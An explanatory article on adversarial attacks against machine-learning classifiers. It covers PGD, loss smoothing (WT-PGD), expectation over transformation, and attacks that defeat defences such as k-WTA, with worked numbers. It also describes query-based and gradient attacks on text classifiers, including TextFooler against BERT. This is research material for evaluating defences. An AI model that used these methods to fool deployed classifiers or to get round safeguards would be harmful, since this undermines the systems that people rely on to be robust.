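# Smoothing the loss function in adversarial attacks, and whether it works on text

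## What does an adversarial attack optimise?

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model get it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early versions to 1988. In 2004 researchers fooled linear spam filters this way, and in 2013 two groups independently found a method that also worked on neural networks. Their method, like most strong attacks since, follows the slopes of a function that measures the model's error. These attacks do badly where the function is rough, so one remedy is to smooth it first. Smoothing is fairly natural for images but more awkward for text, which changes by whole words rather than by small amounts.

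### The objective

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes. It gives each possible label a probability and predicts the label with the highest one. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong this output is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. With two labels, the prediction becomes wrong once the loss passes about 0.69. With a thousand labels there is no such threshold, so a higher loss makes an error more likely but does not guarantee one.

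The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each number in the input. The attacker uses it to change the input in ways that raise the loss, and leaves the model's parameters fixed. Training also uses slopes, but to adjust the parameters and lower the loss.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel value in the photograph by .007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A viewer still sees the same panda, but the network GoogLeNet classified the altered photograph as a gibbon, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

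Write x for the original input, x' for the altered one and L for the loss. The attacker then wants to

$$\text{maximise } L(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{distance}(x, x') \le \epsilon .$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) puts the problem in this form and builds its training method around it. The limit ε represents a human judgement that the two inputs are still the same thing. The problem is trivial without it because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn the picture a uniform grey and fool any classifier. For images, the distance is usually either the largest change to any single pixel value or the Euclidean length of all the changes together.

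Some papers raise the loss and others lower it, but the search is the same kind with the sign reversed. In a targeted attack, where the attacker specifically wants the answer "gibbon", the loss measures distance from "gibbon" and the attacker lowers it. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) also lowers its loss, because it defines the loss as the margin by which the correct label still leads.

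Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a tiny change has such a large effect. The model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker may change every number by at most ε, the output increases most when each number moves by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The output then grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so with ε at .007 the output grows by roughly 1,054m, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size hardly changes the output, because its effects cancel on average.

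Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over short distances. Their fast gradient sign method treats the gradient as a linear model's weights and changes each input value once, by ε, in the direction of the gradient's sign. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4% with ε at 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1. The method was designed for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, and does not try to find the smallest change that works.

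### One step of PGD

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single leap with many short steps and looks at the slopes again after each. (The name comes from minimisation; here the steps go uphill.) In symbols,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L(x^{t}))\big),$$

where α is the step size, ∇L the gradient and Π the operation that returns the result to the allowed region.

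Take the panda again, with pixel values from 0 to 255, and borrow the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs: no value may end more than 8 away from its original, and each step is 2. The attack starts from a random point inside that region. Some steps later, three of the pixel values might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Original value | Current value | Slope of the loss | After the step | After the return |
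|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 127 | +0.0004 | 129 | 128 |
| 60 | 57 | −0.03 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.001 | −1 | 0 |

The first value overshoots its ceiling of 128, so the attack sets it back to 128. The second stays within its limits. The third stops at 0, since no pixel can be darker than that. The second slope is 75 times as steep as the first, yet both values move by 2, because the attack uses only the sign of each slope. The sign therefore matters a great deal, even for slopes so faint that a little roughness in the loss could reverse them.

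The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist such attacks. It classified 87.3% of untouched images correctly, but only 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack is called robust accuracy. It depends on the attack as well as the model, so a weaker attack would have made the same network look safer.

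A better attack probably could not have found much higher losses on these networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from each dataset. The runs ended at many different local maxima, which were far apart but had nearly equal loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist. This evidence comes from networks whose gradients guided the attack well, so it is weaker for a model whose loss surface is so jagged that the gradient at one point is little help in predicting the gradient nearby.

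### What the attacker can see

PGD needs the gradient, and an attacker can compute it exactly only with access to the model's internals. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know this much. Researchers study the white-box case mainly because it tests a model against the worst-case adversary.

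A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. If the replies include probabilities, the attacker can estimate gradients by changing the input slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. If the replies contain only labels, the attacker has to search along the boundary between two answers. The main burden in both cases is the number of queries, though NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

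Attacks on text can be effective using only queries to the model. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) built a query-only attack named TextFooler. It deletes each word in turn to see how much that affects the model's output, then tries near-synonyms for the important words, starting with the most important. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, to tell positive film-review sentences from negative ones. TextFooler cut its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, with an average of 166 queries per sentence. TextFooler never computed a gradient, so results like these are a baseline for judging whether a gradient method for text is worth its extra requirements.

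The third route is transfer. The attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes that the resulting example also fools the real target. It often does, though less often than a direct attack would. When Mądry and colleagues ran their seven-step attack on an independently trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network, the target kept 64.2% accuracy on the resulting examples, against 50.0% when they attacked it directly. Examples from a copy without the protective training barely worked, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

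### From words to numbers

Pixel values are already numbers, and an attacker can raise one by 2 and still have a picture. Text has to be converted into numbers before a network can use it. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) reports that replacing "pleasing" with "satisfying" in the film review sentence "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" changed a classifier's output. Such successes were rare under the paper's strict limits on which words may replace which.

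The model first splits the sentence into tokens, the units it processes. This classifier uses whole words as tokens, so the sentence has seven; many newer models also use pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 20,000 words and "pleasing" is number 4,817. The model can represent "pleasing" as a one-hot vector, a list of 20,000 numbers with a 1 in position 4,817 and 0 everywhere else.

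The network then multiplies the one-hot vector by the embedding table, which holds one row of learned numbers for each word. This picks out row 4,817, the word's embedding. According to the tutorial *Chapter 3 · Embeddings*, the table in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, has 248,320 rows of 1,024 numbers, close to a third of the whole model. After the lookup, the network works only with embeddings, using ordinary arithmetic that has slopes. The transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models, begins with the same lookup.

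The loss has no gradient with respect to a word's vocabulary number, because nothing lies between word 4,817 and word 4,818, and one is not a slightly stronger version of the other. It does have a gradient with respect to the word's embedding, which a white-box attacker can compute just as for pixels. But a step that raises the loss may not lead to another word. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, "pleasing" is at (0.6, 0.2), and the slopes of the loss there are 0.5 and −1.0. A sign step of 0.1 leads to (0.7, 0.1). The network will accept that point and return a higher loss, but probably no word has that embedding, so the attacker has no word to put in the text.

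The loss also has a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector. To get its entry for any word, multiply each number in the word's embedding by the matching slope above and add the results. For "pleasing" that gives 0.5 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.2, or 0.1. If "satisfying" sits at (0.9, 0.1), its entry is 0.35. The difference, 0.25, is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the attacker replaced "pleasing" with "satisfying". Ebrahimi and colleagues rank replacements by this difference, and a single gradient computation covers every word in the vocabulary at every position. However, the estimate assumes that the loss follows a straight line from one word to the next, which is a long distance compared with a pixel's step of 2.

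Guo and colleagues call the space of texts discrete and say that it does not permit gradient-based optimisation directly. The gradient exists, but a small step in the direction it gives does not lead to another text. They also say that distance between texts is hard to define, because inserting "not" is a one-word edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Loss smoothing and its namesakes

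On a jagged loss surface, the slope at a single point is a poor guide. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, argue that several defences for image classifiers appear strong partly because their loss surfaces are jagged. At each PGD step, their attack makes several copies of the current image, adds different random noise to each, computes the gradient at every copy and follows the average. In effect, the attack climbs the smoothed loss, which is the average loss over random changes to the input. The classifier and the limit on the final image stay the same.

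Despite its name, label smoothing has little to do with smoothing the loss in an attack. It softens the labels a model learns from during training, and doesn't average over nearby inputs. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) set the target for the correct label to 1 − α + α/K and the target for each wrong label to α/K, where K is the number of labels and α controls the amount of smoothing. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 0.1 as the textbook value of α. With two labels, a film review marked "positive" would then count as 95% positive and 5% negative. The aim is to keep the model from growing overconfident. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.071 to 0.035.

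Randomised smoothing is easier to confuse with the attack, because it uses the very same Gaussian noise. But it is a defence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier, show it many noisy copies of an image and return the label that wins the most votes. They prove that this majority answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

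$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

from the image, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the panda wins by 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64, on a scale where a distance of 1 could change 1,000 pixels by 8 each. In practice the defender estimates the shares from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. It also costs accuracy. The ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues could certify on 49% of images at a distance of 0.5 got only 67% of untouched images right.

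## How does averaging a loss over nearby inputs smooth it?

An attack that smooths the loss can use the same Gaussian noise as randomised smoothing, but it averages losses instead of counting votes. To each number in the input, the attacker adds a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and then computes the loss of the result. The average over all possible draws is the smoothed loss:

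$$L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(x+\eta)], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here η is the list of random numbers. Their standard deviation σ is the smoothing width, and about two thirds of them are smaller than σ in size. The same average can be written as an integral over every possible input y:

$$L_\sigma(x) = \int L(y)\,\varphi_\sigma(y-x)\,dy,$$

where φ_σ is the bell curve. Each y contributes its loss with a weight that falls off with its distance from x. Mathematicians call this kind of moving average a convolution, and when the weights follow a bell curve they call it the Weierstrass transform. The classical transform has a fixed width, which Eustratiadis and colleagues made adjustable for their attack. The "Gaussian blur" in photo editors is the same operation, but here it blurs the graph of the loss and leaves the picture alone.

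### A ripple on a slope

Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the loss is L(x) = x + 0.3 sin(20x). The x term raises the loss by 1 over this range, but the sine term makes the slope, 1 + 6 cos(20x), swing between 7 and −5. An attack that starts at 0 and takes tiny uphill steps stops at x = 0.087, where the slope reaches zero. The loss there is 0.38, compared with 1.27 at x = 1.

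Averaging doesn't affect the x term, because the noise is zero on average. For the ripple, use the identity

$$\sin(20(x+\eta)) = \sin(20x)\cos(20\eta) + \cos(20x)\sin(20\eta).$$

The average of sin(20η) is zero because positive and negative draws cancel, and the average of cos(20η) is exp(−200σ²). So smoothing multiplies the ripple by exp(−200σ²), and the slope becomes 1 + 6 exp(−200σ²) cos(20x).

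| Width σ | Share of the ripple left | Slope | Share of points with a negative slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 + 6 cos(20x) | 45% |
| 0.05 | 61% | 1 + 3.64 cos(20x) | 41% |
| 0.08 | 28% | 1 + 1.67 cos(20x) | 30% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 1 + 0.81 cos(20x) | 0% |

Smoothing with a width of σ = 0.05 removes more than a third of the ripple's height, but the slope still has the wrong sign almost as often as before. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so this much smoothing helps it very little. The slope is positive everywhere once σ passes 0.095, about three tenths of the distance between neighboring crests. At σ = 0.1, an attack that follows the smoothed slope reaches x = 1.

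### Two formulas for the slope

The attacker needs the gradient of the smoothed loss, and there are two ways to get it. One is to differentiate inside the average:

$$\nabla L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\nabla L(x+\eta)].$$

Eustratiadis and colleagues estimate this average from several noisy copies of the input. The formula is valid if the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it can change by only a limited amount per unit of distance. Such a loss may have kinks, as the losses of many neural networks do. A kink has no slope, but *Zeroth-Order Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization via Gaussian Smoothing* (2025) uses the fact that Gaussian noise has zero probability of landing on one.

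The other way starts from the integral. There x appears only inside the bell curve, so the derivative can fall on the bell curve instead of the loss. Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster (2024), in *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)*, prove that for well-behaved functions either choice gives the same answer. The derivative of φ_σ(y − x) with respect to x is φ_σ(y − x) multiplied by (y − x)/σ². Since y − x is just the noise,

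$$\nabla L_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[L(x+\eta)\,\eta].$$

This formula contains no gradient of L. It multiplies each noisy copy's loss by the noise that produced it, then averages the results. If the copies to the right of x have higher losses than the copies to the left, the average is positive and the smoothed loss rises to the right.

The value-based formula is much noisier. Suppose σ is 0.05 and the loss is 2 everywhere, so the true slope is zero. A typical draw then contributes 2 × 0.05/0.0025, or 40, with a random sign. The usual fix is to subtract L(x) from every L(x + η), which leaves the average unchanged and in this case removes the noise completely. *From Cursed to Competitive* (2026) uses this two-point version and notes that averaging t independent draws divides the bound on its variance by t.

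Subtraction doesn't reduce the error that comes from having many dimensions. If the loss is a straight slope, a single gradient gives the exact answer, while a single value-based draw measures the slope along only one random direction. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so an attacker would have to average about 3,000 draws to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient itself. An attacker who can compute gradients will therefore usually average those. The value-based formula is useful when the attacker can only query the model or when the loss jumps.

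### Where the loss jumps

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares the two formulas on a step function, which is 0 to the left of zero and 1 from there on. (The paper is about robot control, where a collision can make the outcome jump.) The function's slope is zero everywhere except at the step, where it is undefined. Every noisy copy therefore gives a gradient of zero, and averaging more copies doesn't change that. But the smoothed step is an S-curve, and its slope at the centre is 0.4/σ.

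The value-based formula does find this slope. Take σ = 0.1 and suppose the noise values are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. The losses are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the four contributions are 0, 0, 5 and 15. Their average is 5, compared with a true slope of 3.99. The formula works because it compares losses on the two sides of the jump and doesn't use the steepness of the jump itself. Norkin, Pichler and Kozyriev (2023), in *Constrained Global Optimization by Smoothing*, use a value-based formula for discontinuous functions because the gradient average is undefined for them.

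The bell curve of Gaussian noise also helps, because averaging over it once is enough to give the loss a slope everywhere. Averaging a step over uniform noise turns it into a ramp, which still has a kink at each end. According to *Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes* (2025), earlier work with uniform noise had to smooth twice to guarantee a slope everywhere.

A very steep ramp is almost as bad for the gradient average as a true jump. If the step is replaced with a ramp 0.001 wide, which has a slope of 1,000, the gradient average is correct in principle. But with σ at 0.1, only about one noisy copy in 250 lands on the ramp. An attacker who takes 16 copies will miss it 94% of the time and get 16 slopes of zero. The rest of the time, the average will usually be 62.5, about 16 times too high. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. It is hard to detect because when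 every copy misses the ramp, the slopes don't vary, so the estimate looks extremely reliable.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues confirmed the effect on the same kind of test problem in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026). But on standard robotics tasks they got strong results without checking for jumps, by weighting the two estimates according to their measured variance. Neither paper tested image classifiers. Two of the defences that Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked put jumps in the loss, so the averaged gradients in their main attack must omit whatever the jumps contribute to the smoothed slope. The attack still lowered the accuracy of both defences, which suggests that the rest of the gradient was informative enough.

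### How wide should the noise be?

Smoothing shrinks every wave in the loss, including the ones the attacker wants to follow. A wave sin(ωx) keeps a fraction exp(−ω²σ²/2) of its height, where σ is the width of the smoothing, so fine ripples disappear before broad hills. *SEGA* (2025), an attack on models that rate image quality, illustrates this with sin(x) + 0.3 sin(5x) plus random noise. If sin(x) is the signal, a width of 0.1 leaves 88% of the faster ripple. A width of 0.5 leaves 4% of the ripple and 88% of the signal, which is about what an attacker would want. A width of 3 leaves only 1% of the signal, so the loss is nearly flat.

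Standard worst-case bounds show the same trade-off. Let K be the most that the loss can change per unit of distance, and n the number of input numbers. *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) lists a bound of Kσ√n on how much smoothing changes the loss at any point, and a bound of K√n/σ on how much the slope of the smoothed loss changes per unit of distance. Doubling the width σ doubles the first bound and halves the second. The √n appears because small changes to many numbers add up. For example, when σ is 0.05, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 2.8.

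Too much smoothing can also hide an adversarial example. In one dimension, a bell-shaped peak of width 0.01 in the loss keeps only a tenth of its height when σ is 0.1, and in many dimensions it can almost vanish. An input on that peak would still fool the model, but an attack on the smoothed loss would probably miss it.

Researchers choose the width σ by trial, because the formulas depend on how rough the particular loss is. Eustratiadis and colleagues settled on 0.05 for normalised images, after finding that their attack was weaker at smaller and larger values. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, also found that an intermediate width worked best. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the best width was about 15 when they computed gradients on one network and about 20 on another, so a width tuned on one model may not suit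 another.

Another option is to vary the width during the search. Norkin and colleagues start with heavy smoothing, find the best point on the smoothed surface, and start the next search from that point with less smoothing, repeating the process as the width shrinks. Heavy smoothing removes shallow local optima early on, and reducing it gradually restores the detail. Starnes and colleagues warn that the search can still get stuck in a local optimum once the width is small, and that it can't escape unless the width increases again.

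### How many noisy copies?

The formulas above average over infinitely many draws, but a real attacker takes only a few. In the ripple example with σ at 0.1, the smoothed slope is positive everywhere but falls as low as 0.19. At that lowest point, the gradients of individual noisy copies have a standard deviation of about 4.2. The average over 16 copies therefore has the wrong sign roughly 43% of the time, and the attacker would need about 2,000 copies to reduce that to 2 or 3%. Widening the noise to σ = 0.15 reduces the errors with far less computation. It raises the lowest slope to 0.93, and 16 copies then give the wrong sign at most 19% of the time. PGD can tolerate some of these errors because it takes many steps.

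Eustratiadis and colleagues give a general bound on the sampling error. If the attacker averages the losses of m noisy copies of an input with d numbers, then with probability at least 1 − δ the result differs from the true smoothed loss by at most

$$K\sigma\sqrt{\frac{4d\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{2K\ln(1/\delta)}{3m}.$$

The theorem assumes that the input x lies within a distance of 1 from the origin. Its proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which applies to random values confined to a fixed interval. The proof assumes that this interval has length at most K. But the values being averaged are the losses of noisy copies of x, and Gaussian noise can move those copies arbitrarily far from the origin. The proof doesn't work as written, because the loss could keep rising in some direction, and then no finite interval would contain all its possible values.

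The result can be rescued with a different tool. A theorem known as Gaussian concentration, stated in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022), covers any Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise and doesn't require bounded values. Treat the average of the m losses as one function of all the noise in all the copies. Measured in units of σ, that function can change by at most Kσ/√m per unit of distance. The theorem then bounds the error, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

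$$K\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The new bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, a feature of Gaussian concentration that *Maximal Inequalities and Some Applications* (2022) points out. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ at 0.05, 16 copies and a 5% chance of failure, the original bound is 2.5K and the new one is 0.034K. So the original bound is true for any realistic choice of δ, but in this case it is about 74 times looser than the new one.

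Even the tighter bound gives an attacker only modest reassurance. It requires a finite K, which a loss with jumps doesn't have. It also applies to the average loss, whereas the attack follows the average gradient. A ripple of 0.003 sin(2000x) would hardly change any loss value, but its slopes are as steep as those in the example above, so it would make the averaged gradient just as noisy.

### What the method needs from the input

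Both gradient formulas, and the small steps that use them, depend on three conditions. Papers on image attacks seldom mention these conditions because images meet them easily.

First, the model must accept any slightly displaced input. The noise turns a pixel value of 120 into something like 127.3 or 109.8, which an image network can process as readily as a whole number. The noisy copies can exceed the attacker's limit on pixel changes, because only the final image is used as the attack. In the main ImageNet experiments of Wu and colleagues, the smoothing width and the limit were both 15, so the noise pushed about a third of the pixel values past the limit even at the first step.

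The second condition is that a small displacement must change the underlying trend in the loss only a little. In the ripple example, the loss is rough locally, but neighbouring points share a trend, and moving by 0.1 changes that trend by only a tenth of its full rise. If the loss at each point were unrelated to the loss at neighbouring points, averaging would remove the ripple and leave no trend to follow upward.

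Third, the point reached by a small step must be a legal input. The smoothed gradient gives only a direction, and the attacker still has to move that way and reach an input they can submit. This is trivial with an image. If a step leaves a pixel value at 121.6, rounding it to 122 changes it by less than half a grey level.

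## Does smoothing strengthen attacks on defended image classifiers?

Smoothing makes an attack clearly stronger when a defence works by making the loss surface rough. Eustratiadis and colleagues compared their smoothed version of PGD with the ordinary version in 48 settings, and the smoothed attack reduced robust accuracy further in every one. The benefit varies a lot, and some of it disappears when the comparison accounts for the computation each attack uses.

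### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can remove the adversarial examples near an image, or it can leave them there and make the gradient useless for finding them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called such gradients obfuscated. They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

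They found three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The attacker can get around this by running the defence unchanged but computing the slopes as if the rounding step were a similar smooth function. Stochastic gradients come from models that behave randomly each time they run, so each gradient describes only one random draw. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, in which the product of many slopes is close to zero or enormous.

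Attackers can overcome stochastic gradients with expectation over transformation (EoT). They compute the gradient several times at the same image, with a new random draw each time, and follow the average. One of the seven defences randomly switched off parts of the network. Athalye and colleagues cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% by averaging ten draws per step and fixing a numerical fault in the gradient. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. EoT cut its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, although its designers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible".

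Athalye and colleagues had no such success against Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which trains a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. The defended model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and Athalye and colleagues concluded that adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients.

### Rough surfaces without randomness

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) introduced a defence that deliberately disrupts the gradient without using randomness. In each layer of the network, k-WTA keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and a layer computes 3.1, 2.0 and 1.9. It passes on 3.1, 2.0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image turns the computed values into 3.1, 1.94 and 1.96, the layer passes on 3.1, 0 and 1.96 instead. The later layers then receive a very different input, and the loss jumps.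 The gradient only describes how the loss changes while the same outputs remain the k largest.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) plotted the correct label's lead as they moved an image in a random direction. The lead repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped to a new level, all within a 0.1% change to the input. EoT in the strict sense doesn't help here, because recomputing the gradient at the same image gives the same result.

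Eustratiadis and colleagues argue that many randomised defences have a similar problem and their loss surfaces stay rough even after EoT. They tested four defences that add random noise inside the network: PNI, L2P, SE-SNN and their own earlier WCA. They also tested two defences without randomness, k-WTA and Anti-Adversaries (AA). AA puts an extra layer in front of the classifier.

### One step of the smoothed attack

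Their attack, called WT-PGD after the Weierstrass transform, changes only how PGD computes its gradient. At each step it makes m noisy copies of the current image. If the model is random, it computes the gradient n times at each copy; otherwise once is enough. It then averages all of these gradients:

$$g = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla L_{r_j}(x+\eta_i),$$

where η_i is the noise added to copy i and r_j is a draw of the model's own randomness. The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step with this average and discards the noisy copies.

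If every η_i is zero, the formula reduces to EoT. EoT averages over random versions of the model at one image, while smoothing averages over neighbouring images. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) uses "EoT" for both, so a paper that reports using EoT may have averaged over inputs, the model's randomness, or both.

Eustratiadis and colleagues set m and n to 16 and the smoothing width to 0.05. The limit on each pixel value was 8 out of 255, and the attacks ran for 10 or 100 steps. They used one network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and a larger network on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet at full resolution. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

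| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | WT-PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | WT-PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 13.7 |
| L2P | 56.1 | 47.2 | 20.5 | 18.2 |
| SE-SNN | 39.8 | 21.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| WCA | 61.7 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 37.6 |
| AA | 63.2 | 43.9 | 43.6 | 25.9 |
| k-WTA | 58.0 | 33.1 | 48.2 | 30.7 |

At ten steps, smoothing strengthens the attack most against k-WTA, by 24.9 points. At 100 steps, it helps most against WCA, by 21.0 points, but adds only 2.3 points against L2P and 1.4 against SE-SNN, because plain PGD already does most of the damage there. Across all 48 settings, smoothing adds between 0.7 and 28.2 points.

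The same averaging also strengthened two other gradient attacks in all 36 comparisons. It improved ZOO, an attack that estimates slopes from the probabilities a model returns, by 5.7 to 18.2 points, but required more queries.

### Does the gain survive a fair comparison of cost?

WT-PGD computes far more gradients per step than plain PGD. Against k-WTA and AA it computes 16, so ten steps take 160 gradients, which is roughly comparable to the 100 that plain PGD computes in a hundred steps. On k-WTA, ten smoothed steps leave 33.1% accuracy and a hundred plain steps leave 48.2%. The last 90 plain steps lowered accuracy by only 9.8 points, so another 60 would be unlikely to close the gap. Across the four combinations of network and dataset, ten smoothed steps beat a hundred plain ones in seven of the eight comparisons on these two defences and lost the other by 0.3 points.

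Randomised defences are a harder case for smoothing. Each smoothed step needs 16 × 16 = 256 gradients, so ten steps need 2,560. Those ten steps leave L2P with 47.2% accuracy, whereas a hundred steps of plain PGD leave it with 20.5% and use at most 1,600 gradients, even with 16 EoT draws per step. Plain PGD also does better against PNI and SE-SNN on CIFAR-10. Across all 16 comparisons on randomised defences, the ten smoothed steps do better in ten. An attacker who has tried only ten steps of PGD on L2P should probably run more steps before adding smoothing.

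Eustratiadis and colleagues also switched the two kinds of averaging on and off separately, using ten steps on CIFAR-10:

| Averaging used | PNI | L2P | SE-SNN | WCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50.6 | 58.9 | 46.6 | 72.0 |
| EoT only | 49.1 | 54.4 | 39.5 | 58.4 |
| Smoothing only | 48.7 | 55.0 | 39.7 | 61.1 |
| Both | 34.8 | 47.2 | 21.3 | 53.3 |

On SE-SNN, either method alone takes off about 7 points and the two together take off 25. The researchers conclude that the methods are complementary, since each deals with a different source of noise. (The plain PGD figures in the main results are mostly close to the "EoT only" row, so the main comparison probably shows what smoothing adds to EoT.)

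However, the combined attack averages 256 gradients per step and each single method only 16. The researchers did try up to 32 samples of one kind, and neither method alone matched the combination, but 32 is still an eighth of 256. Some of the apparent teamwork may just be more sampling. If every gradient uses a fresh draw of the model's randomness, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{V_{\text{input}}}{m} + \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{mn},$$

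where V_input is the variance between noisy copies and V_model the variance from the model's randomness at a single copy. For a fixed total of 256 gradients, the best choice is then n = 1: 256 different copies with one draw each. Smoothing would do EoT's work along the way. (This fails if the software uses one random draw for a whole batch of copies.) A fair test would compare the combined attack with 256 noisy copies and with 256 EoT draws, and the paper reports neither.

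How long an attack takes matters much less for judging a defence than for choosing an attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that if two defences are equally robust, the one that takes ten times longer to attack is no safer. By that standard, k-WTA should be judged by its accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has run.

### Much larger averages against k-WTA

Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-WTA by averaging over nearby inputs two years before WT-PGD, as Eustratiadis and colleagues acknowledge. Tramèr's team first ran plain PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged over 20,000 noisy copies of the input at each of 100 steps, with a smoothing width of 8/255, and accuracy fell to 0%. For a version of k-WTA with adversarial training, accuracy fell to 0.16%, compared with the 50.0% reported in the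 original paper.

So the 30.7% that remains after 100 steps of WT-PGD is very unlikely to be real robustness, even allowing for differences between the trained networks. The rough surface also seems to have made the adversarial training less effective, since adversarial training gives much better protection on its own. A likely reason is that the attack used during training couldn't find good adversarial examples for the model to learn from.

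The larger number of copies may not be the whole explanation. The formula that Tramèr and colleagues print averages gradients, but their text proposes estimating slopes from differences in the loss, and the SecML-Torch software library's tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* describes the attack that way too. The formula also divides by σ, which suits an estimate from loss values better than an average of gradients. This matters for k-WTA because gradients miss jumps in the loss, while differences between loss values capture them. None of these papers separates the effect of the formula from the effect of the sample size. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues uses about two million noisy copies per image, compared with 1,600 for WT-PGD over 100 steps.

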